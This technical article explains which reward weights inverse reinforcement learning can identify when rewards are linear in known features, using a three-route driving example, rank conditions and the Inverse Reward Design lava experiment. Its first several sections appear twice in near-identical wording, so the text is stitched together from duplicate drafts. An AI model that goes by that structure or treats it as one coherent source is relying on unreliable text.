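# Which reward weights remain undetermined when the reward is linear in known features

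## Rewards built from known features, and what demonstrations can reveal about them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward function, which scores every action in every situation, from a record of the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total score. Researchers studied the inverse problem before it had this name. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and that economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s.

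Demonstrations are useful partly because many tasks are easier to perform than to score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they doubted that they could write down how much each factor counts.

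Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the main obstacle to inferring a reward from behaviour, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere belongs to that set because it makes every action equally good. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls finding just any reward that fits "not particularly meaningful" and looks instead for rewards that agree with prior knowledge about their structure.

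Analysts often assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features they chose in advance, such as minutes of driving or a toll. Only the weights are then unknown. This makes the problem much smaller, but several weight vectors may still explain the same demonstrations.

### Policies, values and feature expectations

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a probability P(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected total of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γ^t. An optimal policy has the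 highest value of any policy.

Now let φ(s,a) be a list of d features, each a known numerical function of state and action. The reward is linear if one weight vector w gives the reward everywhere:

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_dφ_d(s,a).

The feature matrix Φ has one row per state-action pair and one column per feature, so the reward function is r = Φw, where w is the weight vector. The reward span is the set of rewards that some weight vector can produce, which is the column space of Φ.

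Linearity carries over from single rewards to whole policies. Abbeel and Ng's derivation takes three steps:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t)]
= E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t,a_t)]
= w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t,a_t)] = w·μ(π).

The middle line substitutes the linear reward, and the last line moves w outside the expectation because w is constant. The remaining expectation, μ(π), is the vector of feature expectations, which contains the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. For example, if γ is 0.9 and a policy leads to three minutes of gravel now and one more minute a step later, its gravel entry is 3 + 0.9 = 3.9. Two policies with the same μ have the same value under every w, even if they behave differently.

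### Three routes, and what linearity buys

Suppose a driver chooses each morning among three routes to the same destination. An observer records two features of each route, minutes on gravel and hills climbed:

A = (4, 0), B = (1, 2), C = (0, 5).

The driver's reward for a trip is −a·gravel − b·hills, so the weight vector is w = (−a, −b). The reward is −4a for route A, −a − 2b for route B, and −5b for route C. The values of a and b can each be positive or negative; a driver who enjoys climbing would have a negative b. Each route counts as one action and the trips are short, so discounting doesn't affect the rewards.

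The linear assumption reduces the observer's unknowns from three rewards, one per route, to two weights. The reduction is trivial here but grows quickly with the size of the problem. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections), and fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers. A separate reward for every transition would have meant 900,000 unknowns, so they used 22 features, which counted miles of each kind of road and turns of each type. The same 22 weights applied to every destination, and they also assign a reward to roads that no taxi in the data used.

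Having far fewer unknowns matters because behaviour doesn't provide enough equations to determine an unrestricted reward. Cao and colleagues show that with n states and k actions in each, the reward function has n·k entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so a policy provides at most n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n entries stay free. Their first theorem, which assumes a demonstrator who randomizes in a particular way described below, says that for any choice of a number v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function yields both the observed policy and those numbers as the values of the states. For Pittsburgh, this count gives roughly 900,000 unknowns and 600,000 independent observations, even with perfect knowledge of every driver's habits. A reward that is linear in the known features has only 22 unknowns for the same 600,000 equations.

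Having few features does not guarantee that the weights can be identified, because equations can repeat one another and some changes of the weights may cancel out of all of them. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) remark in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. They still need a rank condition, which checks that enough of the equations are independent, to conclude that the reward is identified.

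### Weights, rewards and behaviour

Weights determine a reward, and the reward determines behaviour. The observer travels in the opposite direction and can lose the trail twice.

Different weights may give the same reward. If the observer records time on gravel in both minutes and seconds, a weight of −60 on minutes gives the same reward as a weight of −1 on seconds in every state and for every action, so no demonstration could separate them. Rolland and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the features are linearly independent, which means that no non-zero weight vector gives a reward of zero everywhere.

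Different rewards may also give the same behaviour. If the driver pays a fixed fee for every trip, whatever the route, all three rewards fall by the same amount and the driver's choice of route doesn't change. Potential-based shaping, which adds a term η(s) − γE[η(s')] to the reward, is a much larger family of changes with the same effect. These changes alter the reward function itself, so an observer could detect them by seeing the driver's reward directly, but not from the trips alone.

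Saying that two weight vectors give the same reward is therefore a stronger claim than saying that they give the same behaviour, and a method can succeed at one level while failing at another. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their learner performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own unknown reward, but they note that it may never recover that reward.

The distinction also affects how to score a learned reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the numerical distance between the learned reward and the true one is a poor measure. Rescaling a reward can change it greatly without changing the optimal policy, while two rewards that differ at only a few state-action pairs can lead to quite different behaviour. Counting the states where the resulting policies disagree is not much better, since one wrong action at a crucial moment can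 ruin the task. They settle on the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward. This measure is sensible, but it can be used only in tests where the experimenter already knows the true reward.

In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) distinguish reward differences that never change the optimal policy, such as scale and shaping, from differences that do change it, though perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reached. In that case, two weight vectors appear to produce the same behaviour until the agent is put in one of those states.

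### An expert who never errs and an expert who sometimes does

How much the trips reveal depends on how the driver turns rewards into choices. Two models cover most of the literature.

An optimal expert always takes an action of highest value. Suppose the driver takes B every morning. Then B must be worth at least as much as A and at least as much as C:

3a − 2b ≥ 0 and 3b − a ≥ 0.

Many weights satisfy these inequalities. With a = b = 1 the routes are worth −4, −3 and −5, and with a = 2 and b = 1 they are worth −8, −4 and −5. Route B is best in both cases. The weights a = b = 0 also satisfy the inequalities, because all three routes then tie. The set of all weights that satisfy them is called the consistent cone. Cao and colleagues explain that an optimal expert reveals so little about the weights because its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. If b stays at 1 and a rises from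 1, the driver keeps taking B until a passes 3, then takes C on every trip.

A soft-optimal expert maximizes the reward plus an entropy bonus, which is a bonus for spreading choices over several actions. The size of the bonus is the temperature β. Such an expert takes every action with some positive probability, and better actions more often. For a single choice among routes the rule is

probability of a route = exp(reward of the route / β) / (sum of the same expression over all routes).

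The sum in the denominator cancels in the ratio of two routes' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, equals the difference in the routes' rewards divided by β.

Suppose the driver has temperature 1 and takes A, B and C in 20%, 70% and 10% of trips. The comparison of B with A and of B with C gives two equations:

3a − 2b = ln(0.7/0.2) = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.253
3b − a = ln(0.7/0.1) = ln 7 ≈ 1.946.

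Substituting a = 3b − ln 7 into the upper equation gives 7b = ln 3.5 + 3 ln 7 ≈ 7.091, so b ≈ 1.013 and a ≈ 1.093. The left-hand sides of the equations are the same expressions that had to be non-negative for the optimal driver. The observer previously knew only that B was no worse than the other routes, but can now work out how much better it is from the frequencies of the inferior routes.

| Weights (a, b) | Optimal driver takes | Soft-optimal driver takes A / B / C |
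|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | B | 24% / 67% / 9% |
| (2, 1) | B | 1% / 72% / 27% |
| (1.093, 1.013) | B | 20% / 70% / 10% |

The entropy bonus explains why the driver would mix routes. The soft-optimal driver averages 1.5 minutes of gravel and 1.9 hills per trip, which is worth about −3.56 at the recovered weights. Always taking B would be worth −3.12. Mixing loses 0.44 of reward but gains an entropy bonus of 0.80, so it is better by the driver's own standard, which counts both.

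The observer can determine the weights uniquely here only if the temperature β is known. Otherwise, the scale of the weights is hard to distinguish from the randomness of the driver.

Longer problems work in the same way, with feature expectations in the place of route totals. Write μ(s,a) for the feature expectations of someone who starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the expert's policy. An optimal expert who takes action a* in state s satisfies, for every alternative a,

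w·[μ(s,a*) − μ(s,a)] ≥ 0.

For the soft-optimal expert, Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives that the log-odds of two actions equal the difference of their long-run values at temperature 1. Those values include future entropy bonuses as well as rewards. Let h(s,a) be the expected discounted entropy of the expert's later choices, and the equation for any two actions a and a' reads

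β ln[π(a|s)/π(a'|s)] = w·[μ(s,a) − μ(s,a')] + β[h(s,a) − h(s,a')].

An observer who knows the environment, the policy, the discount factor and the temperature can compute everything in the equation except w. So for any horizon, the optimal expert's behavior gives linear inequalities on the weights, and the soft-optimal expert's behavior gives linear equations. In the route example, nothing follows the choice, so the h terms are zero.

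Gleave and Toyer defend the soft-optimal model of human behavior as a way to treat a demonstrator's lapses as random mistakes, so that one poor choice does not rule out every sensible reward. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021), which uses the terms of econometrics, instead assumes that drivers act optimally and look random only because the observer misses part of what they care about.

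## Rewards built from known features, and what demonstrations can reveal about them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function, which scores every action in every situation, from a record of the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Researchers studied the inverse problem before it was called IRL. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

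Learning a reward from demonstrations is attractive partly because many tasks are easier to perform than to score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians. Both could drive competently, but they doubted that they could say how much each factor counts.

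Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the main obstacle, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes every action equally good. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls merely finding some reward that fits the behaviour "not particularly meaningful" and looks instead for rewards that agree with prior knowledge about their structure.

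Analysts often assume that the reward is linear, a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, such as minutes of driving or a toll. This shrinks the problem a great deal because only the weights are unknown, though several weight vectors may still explain the same demonstrations.

### Policies, values and feature expectations

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a probability P(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, and the value of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards. A policy is optimal if no other policy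 has a higher value.

Now let φ(s,a) be a list of d features, each a known numerical function of state and action. The reward is linear if one weight vector w gives the reward everywhere:

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_dφ_d(s,a).

The feature matrix Φ has one row per state-action pair and one column per feature, so the reward function is r = Φw, where w is the weight vector. The reward span is the set of rewards that some weight vector can produce, which is the column space of Φ.

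Linearity carries over from single rewards to whole policies. Abbeel and Ng's derivation is short:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t)]

= E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t,a_t)]

= w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t,a_t)] = w·μ(π).

The middle line substitutes the linear reward. The last line moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because w is constant. The remaining expectation, μ(π), is the vector of feature expectations, which lists the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. If a policy brings three minutes of gravel now and one more minute a step later, and γ is 0.9, its gravel entry is 3 + 0.9 = 3.9. Two policies with the same μ have the same value under every w, even if they drive differently.

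### Three routes, and what linearity buys

Suppose a driver chooses each morning among three routes to the same destination. An observer records two features of each route, minutes on gravel and hills climbed:

A = (4, 0), B = (1, 2), C = (0, 5).

The driver's reward for a trip is −a·gravel − b·hills, so the weight vector is w = (−a, −b). Route A is worth −4a, route B is worth −a − 2b, and route C is worth −5b. Both a and b can have either sign; a driver who enjoys climbing would have a negative b. Each route counts as one action and the trips are short, so there is no discounting.

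The linear assumption reduces the observer's unknowns from three rewards, one per route, to two weights. The reduction is small here, but it grows quickly with the size of the problem. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections), and fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers. A separate reward for every transition would have meant 900,000 unknowns. They instead used 22 features, which counted the miles on each kind of road and the turns of each type. The same 22 weights applied to every destination and also determined rewards for roads that no taxi in the data used.

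Having fewer unknowns matters because behaviour cannot supply enough equations to determine an unrestricted reward. Cao and colleagues show that with n states and k actions in each, the reward function has n·k entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so a policy supplies at most n(k − 1) independent equations, and n entries stay free. Their first theorem concerns an expert who takes better actions more often but not always. It shows that for any choice of numbers v(s), one for each state, exactly one reward function yields both the observed policy and those numbers as the values of the states. For Pittsburgh, an unrestricted reward has roughly 900,000 unknowns against 600,000 independent equations, even with perfect knowledge of the drivers' habits. A reward built from the known features has only 22 unknowns against the same 600,000 equations.

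However, this does not guarantee that the equations determine the weights, because equations can repeat one another and some changes of the weights may cancel out of all of them. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) remark that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify, but they still need a rank condition, which checks that enough of the equations are independent.

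### Weights, rewards and behaviour

Weights determine a reward, and the reward determines behaviour. The observer travels in the opposite direction and can lose the trail twice.

Different weights may give the same reward. If the observer records time on gravel in both minutes and seconds, a weight of −60 on minutes gives the same reward as a weight of −1 on seconds. No demonstration could distinguish these weights, because the rewards are equal for every state and action. Rolland and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the features are linearly independent, which means that no non-zero weight vector gives a reward of zero everywhere.

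Different reward functions may also give the same behaviour. If the driver is charged a fixed fee for every trip, all three rewards fall by the same amount and the driver's choice stays the same. Potential-based shaping, which adds a term η(s) − γE[η(s')] to the reward, gives a much larger family of changes that preserve the optimal policy. An observer who could see the driver's reward directly would notice these changes, but one who sees only the trips cannot detect them.

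Saying that two weight vectors give the same reward is therefore a stronger claim than saying they give the same behaviour, and a method can succeed on behaviour without recovering the reward. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their learner performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, but they add that it may never recover that reward.

The distinction also affects how to score a learned reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the numerical distance between the learned reward and the true one is a poor measure. Multiplying a reward by ten changes its values greatly but not its optimal policy, and two rewards that differ in only a few state-action pairs can lead to quite different behaviour. Counting the states where the two rewards' optimal policies disagree is not much better, since one wrong action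 at a crucial moment can ruin the task. They settle on the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward. This measure is sensible, but it can be computed only in tests where the experimenter already knows the true reward.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward differences that never change the optimal policy, such as scale and shaping, from differences that do change it, though perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reached. Rewards whose optimal policies differ only in those states appear to produce the same behaviour until the agent is placed in one of them.

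### An expert who never errs and an expert who sometimes does

How much the trips reveal depends on how the driver turns rewards into choices.

An optimal expert always takes an action of highest value. Suppose the driver takes B every morning. Then B must be worth at least as much as A and at least as much as C:

3a − 2b ≥ 0 and 3b − a ≥ 0.

Many weights satisfy these inequalities. With a = b = 1 the routes are worth −4, −3 and −5, and with a = 2 and b = 1 they are worth −8, −4 and −5, so route B is best both times. The weights a = b = 0 also satisfy the inequalities, because all three routes then tie. The set of all weights that satisfy them is the consistent cone. Cao and colleagues explain that such an expert reveals so little about the reward because an optimal agent's choice does not vary smoothly with it. As a rises from 1 while b stays at 1, the driver keeps taking B until a passes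 3, then takes C on every trip.

A soft-optimal expert maximizes the reward plus an entropy bonus, which is a bonus for spreading choices over several actions. The size of the bonus is the temperature β. Such an expert takes every action with some positive probability, and better actions more often. For a single choice among routes the rule is

probability of a route = exp(reward of the route / β) / (sum of the same expression over all routes).

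The sum in the denominator cancels in the ratio of two routes' probabilities, so the logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, equals the difference in the routes' rewards divided by β.

Suppose the driver has temperature 1 and takes A, B and C in 20%, 70% and 10% of trips. Comparing B with A and then with C gives two equations:

3a − 2b = ln(0.7/0.2) = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.253

3b − a = ln(0.7/0.1) = ln 7 ≈ 1.946.

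Substituting a = 3b − ln 7 into the upper equation gives 7b = ln 3.5 + 3 ln 7 ≈ 7.091, so b ≈ 1.013 and a ≈ 1.093. The left-hand sides are the same expressions that had to be non-negative for the optimal driver. In that case the observer could infer only that B was at least as good as the other routes, but now the observer can use the frequencies of the inferior routes to work out how much better B is.

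| Weights (a, b) | Optimal driver takes | Soft-optimal driver takes A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | B | 24% / 67% / 9% |
| (2, 1) | B | 1% / 72% / 27% |
| (1.093, 1.013) | B | 20% / 70% / 10% |

The entropy bonus explains the detours. On average, the soft-optimal driver meets 1.5 minutes of gravel and 1.9 hills per trip, which gives a reward of −3.564 at the recovered weights. Always taking B would give −3.119. The driver's mixture of routes loses 0.445 of reward but gains 0.802 of entropy bonus, so it scores higher on the driver's own objective, which counts both. The recovered weights are unique only if the temperature is known, because otherwise the observer cannot tell whether the driver has strong preferences or just chooses with little randomness.

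Longer problems work in the same way, with feature expectations in the place of route totals. Write μ(s,a) for the feature expectations of someone who starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the expert's policy. An optimal expert who takes action a* in state s satisfies, for every alternative a,

w·[μ(s,a*) − μ(s,a)] ≥ 0.

For the soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives that the log-odds of two actions equal the difference of their long-run values. Those values include future entropy bonuses as well as rewards. Let h(s,a) be the expected discounted entropy of the expert's later choices, and at any temperature the equation for two actions a and a' reads

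β ln[π(a|s)/π(a'|s)] = w·[μ(s,a) − μ(s,a')] + β[h(s,a) − h(s,a')].

An observer who knows the environment, the policy, the discount factor and the temperature can compute everything in the equation except w. So the optimal expert gives linear inequalities on the weights and the soft-optimal expert gives linear equations, however long the horizon. In the route example, the h terms are zero because nothing follows the choice.

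Whether real drivers behave like this is debatable. Gleave and Toyer defend the entropy bonus because it treats a demonstrator's lapses as random mistakes, so one poor choice does not rule out every sensible reward. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) instead assumes that drivers act optimally and look random only because the observer misses part of what they care about. Kang proves that if the missing part is a fresh random shock to each action, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a standard choice in econometrics), the two accounts predict identical choice probabilities. No record of states and actions can then distinguish the two accounts, but finding w does not require choosing between them.

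Other models of a noisy driver lead to different equations. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. In their model, each route gets a third of the trips. If the driver instead randomizes at each junction according to the best route still available, the separate route gets half the trips and the other two get a quarter each. An observer who assumed the first model would wrongly infer from these shares that the driver prefers the separate route.

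### When the features leave something out

All these equations assume that the true reward is an exact linear combination of the features, r = Φw* for some weight vector w*. If the driver's randomness comes from hidden shocks, the assumption applies to the reward without those shocks. Under this assumption, any remaining doubt about w* is due to ambiguity, not to a missing feature.

When Abbeel and Ng add an error term to the linear reward, their learner falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest error, so small departures from linearity need not be serious. Real maps can contain larger errors. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes a road in Nottingham that was wrongly marked as private in the data because of a gate that never closes. The paper's sparse model, with 360 million parameters,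 corrected the mistake by learning a large positive reward for that one segment. A model with only a handful of weights on shared road properties could hardly do so without changing the reward of every other gated road.

In a group of metropolitan areas, under maximum-entropy fitting, the sparse reward reproduced 49% of driving trips exactly, compared with 45% for the plain linear reward. But the extra freedom made the model give the observed routes less probability on average, raising the average negative log-likelihood from 4.4 to 26.7.

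A perfect fit doesn't prove that the features suffice, either. In the route example, any three positive frequencies yield some a and b. Suppose that route A also has a toll, unknown to the observer, that lowers its reward by one unit. The weights that produce the 20%, 70% and 10% frequencies are then a ≈ 0.664 and b ≈ 0.870, but the observer still computes 1.093 and 1.013 and reproduces every frequency. The observer would need a fourth route to detect the error. If that route had two minutes of gravel, one hill and no toll, the observer would predict 92 trips on it for every 100 on B, but the driver would make 123.

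## Redundant, constant and absent features

The unrecorded toll on route A is a problem of too few features, but having too many causes a different problem, because some weights can then change without changing the reward.

### Features that repeat one another

Suppose the observer also records dust, and every minute on gravel raises two units of it. The three routes become

A = (4, 0, 8), B = (1, 2, 2), C = (0, 5, 0).

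If the weight on dust is −c, the reward for a trip is

−a·gravel − b·hills − c·dust = −(a + 2c)·gravel − b·hills.

The weights a and c affect the reward only through the sum a + 2c. The observer, seeing the soft-optimal driver take the routes in 20%, 70% and 10% of trips, can work out that a + 2c ≈ 1.093 and b ≈ 1.013. The values a = 1.093, c = 0 fit, as do a = 0, c = 0.547 and a = 3.093, c = −1. The last pair describes a driver who enjoys dust, so the observer can't determine even the sign of c.

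In general, features are collinear if some non-zero vector v satisfies Φv = 0. Then

Φ(w + v) = Φw + Φv = Φw,

so w and w + v are the same reward, as is w plus any multiple of v. In the example v = (2, 0, −1), because twice the gravel minus the dust is zero on every route. The number of independent directions like this is d − rank Φ, where the rank is the number of linearly independent columns. Here it is 3 − 2 = 1.

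A combination u·w of the weights has the same value for all these weight vectors exactly when u·v = 0 for every v with Φv = 0. The vector u = (1, 0, 2) satisfies this condition, since 2 − 2 = 0, so the observer may still be able to learn a + 2c. The vector (0, 1, 0) also satisfies it, so the duplicate feature does not make b ambiguous.

Collinearity is harder to spot when it involves more than two features. If an observer records minutes on gravel, minutes on tarmac and total minutes, the total is always the sum of the other two, even when no two columns are proportional. Computing the rank of the feature matrix reveals this dependence, which pairwise checks would miss. A fitting algorithm will still return a single weight vector, but how it splits the weight among redundant features depends on its penalty on the weights, not on the driver's behaviour.

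Published rank conditions differ on whether a duplicate counts as a failure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require that

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ,

where the columns of Ξ span the shaping terms and any safety constraints on the expert. Their condition guarantees a unique reward Φw. Adding a duplicate column to Φ changes neither side of the equation, so the test can succeed while w stays ambiguous. The condition of Rolland and colleagues for two experts is stricter. When no combination of features is constant, it requires a matrix with 2n + d columns, for n states, to have full rank, and a duplicate feature makes that impossible. An analyst who wants to interpret the weights, and not just use the reward, should therefore also check that rank Φ = d.

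### Which rows count

The rank of Φ depends on which rows the analyst includes. Suppose the map also shows a damp forest track, closed to cars, with two minutes of gravel, no hills and one unit of dust. On that row, twice the gravel minus the dust is 3 instead of zero, so the three features are independent over the whole map, and w and w + v are different rewards. The two rewards still lead to the same trips because the features remain collinear over the open routes. If the council opens the track, the driver's choices begin to carry information about c.

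In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) keep only the rows for accessible states, which are those that some policy can reach. An analyst could also keep only the rows that appear in the demonstrations. For a soft-optimal expert, this makes no difference in the long run because the expert eventually tries every available action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly states that behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and up to changes on state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

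For an optimal expert, keeping only the demonstrated rows discards useful information about the rejected options. A driver who always takes B leaves a record with one row, which has rank 1, but the observer also knows that the driver could have taken A or C.

Behaviour depends on how the available options differ. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider the space spanned by the differences between the feature totals of all trajectories possible in an environment. They prove that if a second environment adds a new direction to that space, some wrong weight vector fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second. They illustrate this with two small gridworlds that have the same two features, white cells and grey cells, and the same true weights, but different layouts.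 The expert's behaviour in one grid rules out every weight vector that its behaviour in the other rules out, and some others too. An observer who saw only the less informative grid could not rule out those others, however many demonstrations they collected.

### An unavoidable fee, an avoided toll and ice that never forms

A weight can be poorly determined for quite different reasons, even when no feature is a copy of another. Replace dust with three other features and add a fourth open route, D:

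| Route | Gravel | Hills | Fee | Toll | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every trip incurs the fee, only D has a toll, and the observer collects the data in summer, when no road is icy. This matrix has five columns and rank 4, and the missing rank comes from the column of zeros for ice. So the rank of Φ gives no warning about the fee. But the driver compares routes, and the differences from B are

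A − B = (3, −2, 0, 0, 0)

C − B = (−1, 3, 0, 0, 0)

D − B = (0, −1, 0, 1, 0).

These have rank 3, which leaves two unidentified directions, along which the weights can change without affecting the behaviour. They are the weight on the fee and the weight on ice.

A fixed fee does not affect the driver's choice, and neither does any other feature whose expected total is the same under every available policy. A constant amount per step is not enough, because the total can still differ between policies. For example, a charge of one unit per minute adds up to more on a slow route, so the driver's choices depend on its weight.

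Totals can be equal without any fee. In one 5-by-5 grid that Shehab and colleagues tested, a wall forces an agent starting in the bottom left corner to go up the left-hand column. Every path crosses those cells in the same way, so the reward on them could change without changing the agent's policy.

A combination of features can be constant even if each feature varies. In the same walled grid, Shehab and colleagues placed a burger joint and a vehicle charging station, and used the negative of the distance to each as a feature. The policy determined the reward exactly for three of their four placements, but only up to an added constant for the other. This happens when the two landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then add up to 8 in every cell. Raising both weights by the same amount therefore lowers the reward equally everywhere, so the observer can learn the difference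 between the weights but not the weights themselves.

Constant features can also cause a problem when fitting the weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that a constant reward satisfies all the optimality constraints but fails to separate the demonstrators from anyone else, and that a solver may return it. Dropping the constant column removes this solution, but this sets the weight to zero only by convention, and the driver may still dislike the fee.

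**The toll.** Suppose an optimal driver takes B every day although D is open. With a weight of −c on the toll, B must be worth at least as much as D:

−a − 2b ≥ −a − b − c, so c ≥ b.

The driver dislikes the toll at least as much as one hill. The weight c has no upper limit, since c = 2 and c = 1,000 predict the same trips when a = b = 1. The lower limit depends on the avoided route's other features. If D had three hills instead of one, the inequality would be c ≥ −b, and a driver who dislikes hills might avoid D while being indifferent to the toll or even liking it.

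A soft-optimal driver would take D occasionally, which gives an equation instead of a bound. One trip on D for every ten on B means c − b = ln 10, so c ≈ 3.32 at the earlier value of b. If a finite record contains no trips on D, the best-fitting c grows without limit.

No route has any ice, so the data do not restrict the weight on ice. It could be strongly negative, zero or positive.

Ice and the fee are mathematically equivalent in the summer data. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Inverse Reward Design* that shifting the features of every trajectory by the same vector leaves their inference about the weights unchanged. Subtracting 1 from the fee column makes it all zeros, like the ice column. The two could differ later, because the first frost might put ice only on B, while the fee stays irrelevant as long as every route carries it.

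### The lava experiment

The experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* uses lava, a feature of the same sort as ice. A designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that must cross a grid to a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which Alice never considered.

The robot receives Alice's reward function, not demonstrations, but it uses the function only as evidence about what she wanted on the training map. Let φ̃ be the expected feature totals of the behaviour that her reward produces there. The probability of a weight vector w, given her reward, is proportional to

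P(w) · exp(k w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior probability, k is larger for a more reliable designer, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that Alice might have written. With one of the paper's two approximations for Z, this becomes maximum-entropy IRL on k imaginary demonstrations with feature totals φ̃, so the result applies to demonstrations too.

The lava total is zero for every path on the training map, so the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, receiving Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the lava weight.

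Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a literal robot, which maximized Alice's reward as written, with a cautious one, which sampled weight vectors from the distribution above and planned for the worst of them at each step. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the simplest version, each terrain, including lava, had its own feature, and they drew Alice's weights at random. The cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than the literal one, though the paper reports the shares only in a bar chart.

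A harder version had no lava feature. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and Alice's reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains. The cautious robot again avoided the lava. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could classify a lava cell as the target. In another version, two sensors produced features that were exact duplicates in training but differed on lava in the test. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

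The planning rule kept the robot out of the lava, since the inference had produced no information about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximizing the expected reward over the sampled weights is equivalent to using their average. With a prior centred on zero, that average would give lava a weight of zero, and the robot would drive straight through it. Under worst-case planning, the robot avoids every unfamiliar feature, so it would also avoid a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a policy that favours actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. This policy has the same drawback, because the variance is the same whether the unknown feature is gold or lava.

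Worst-case planning also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the features. If the analyst shifts the features so that one of two actions has zero for every feature, worst-case planning selects that action unless every sampled weight vector favours the other. The shift can therefore change the robot's behaviour without changing the distribution over the weights. In a preliminary comparison, setting the average features of the training map to zero gave the best results.

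### Variables the agent cannot influence

The fee never varies, but a feature such as rain can vary a great deal and still have the same expected total whatever the driver does. Rain is an exogenous variable, meaning its next value depends on its present value but not on the agent's action or the rest of the state. It may still influence everything else, for instance by slowing travel on gravel.

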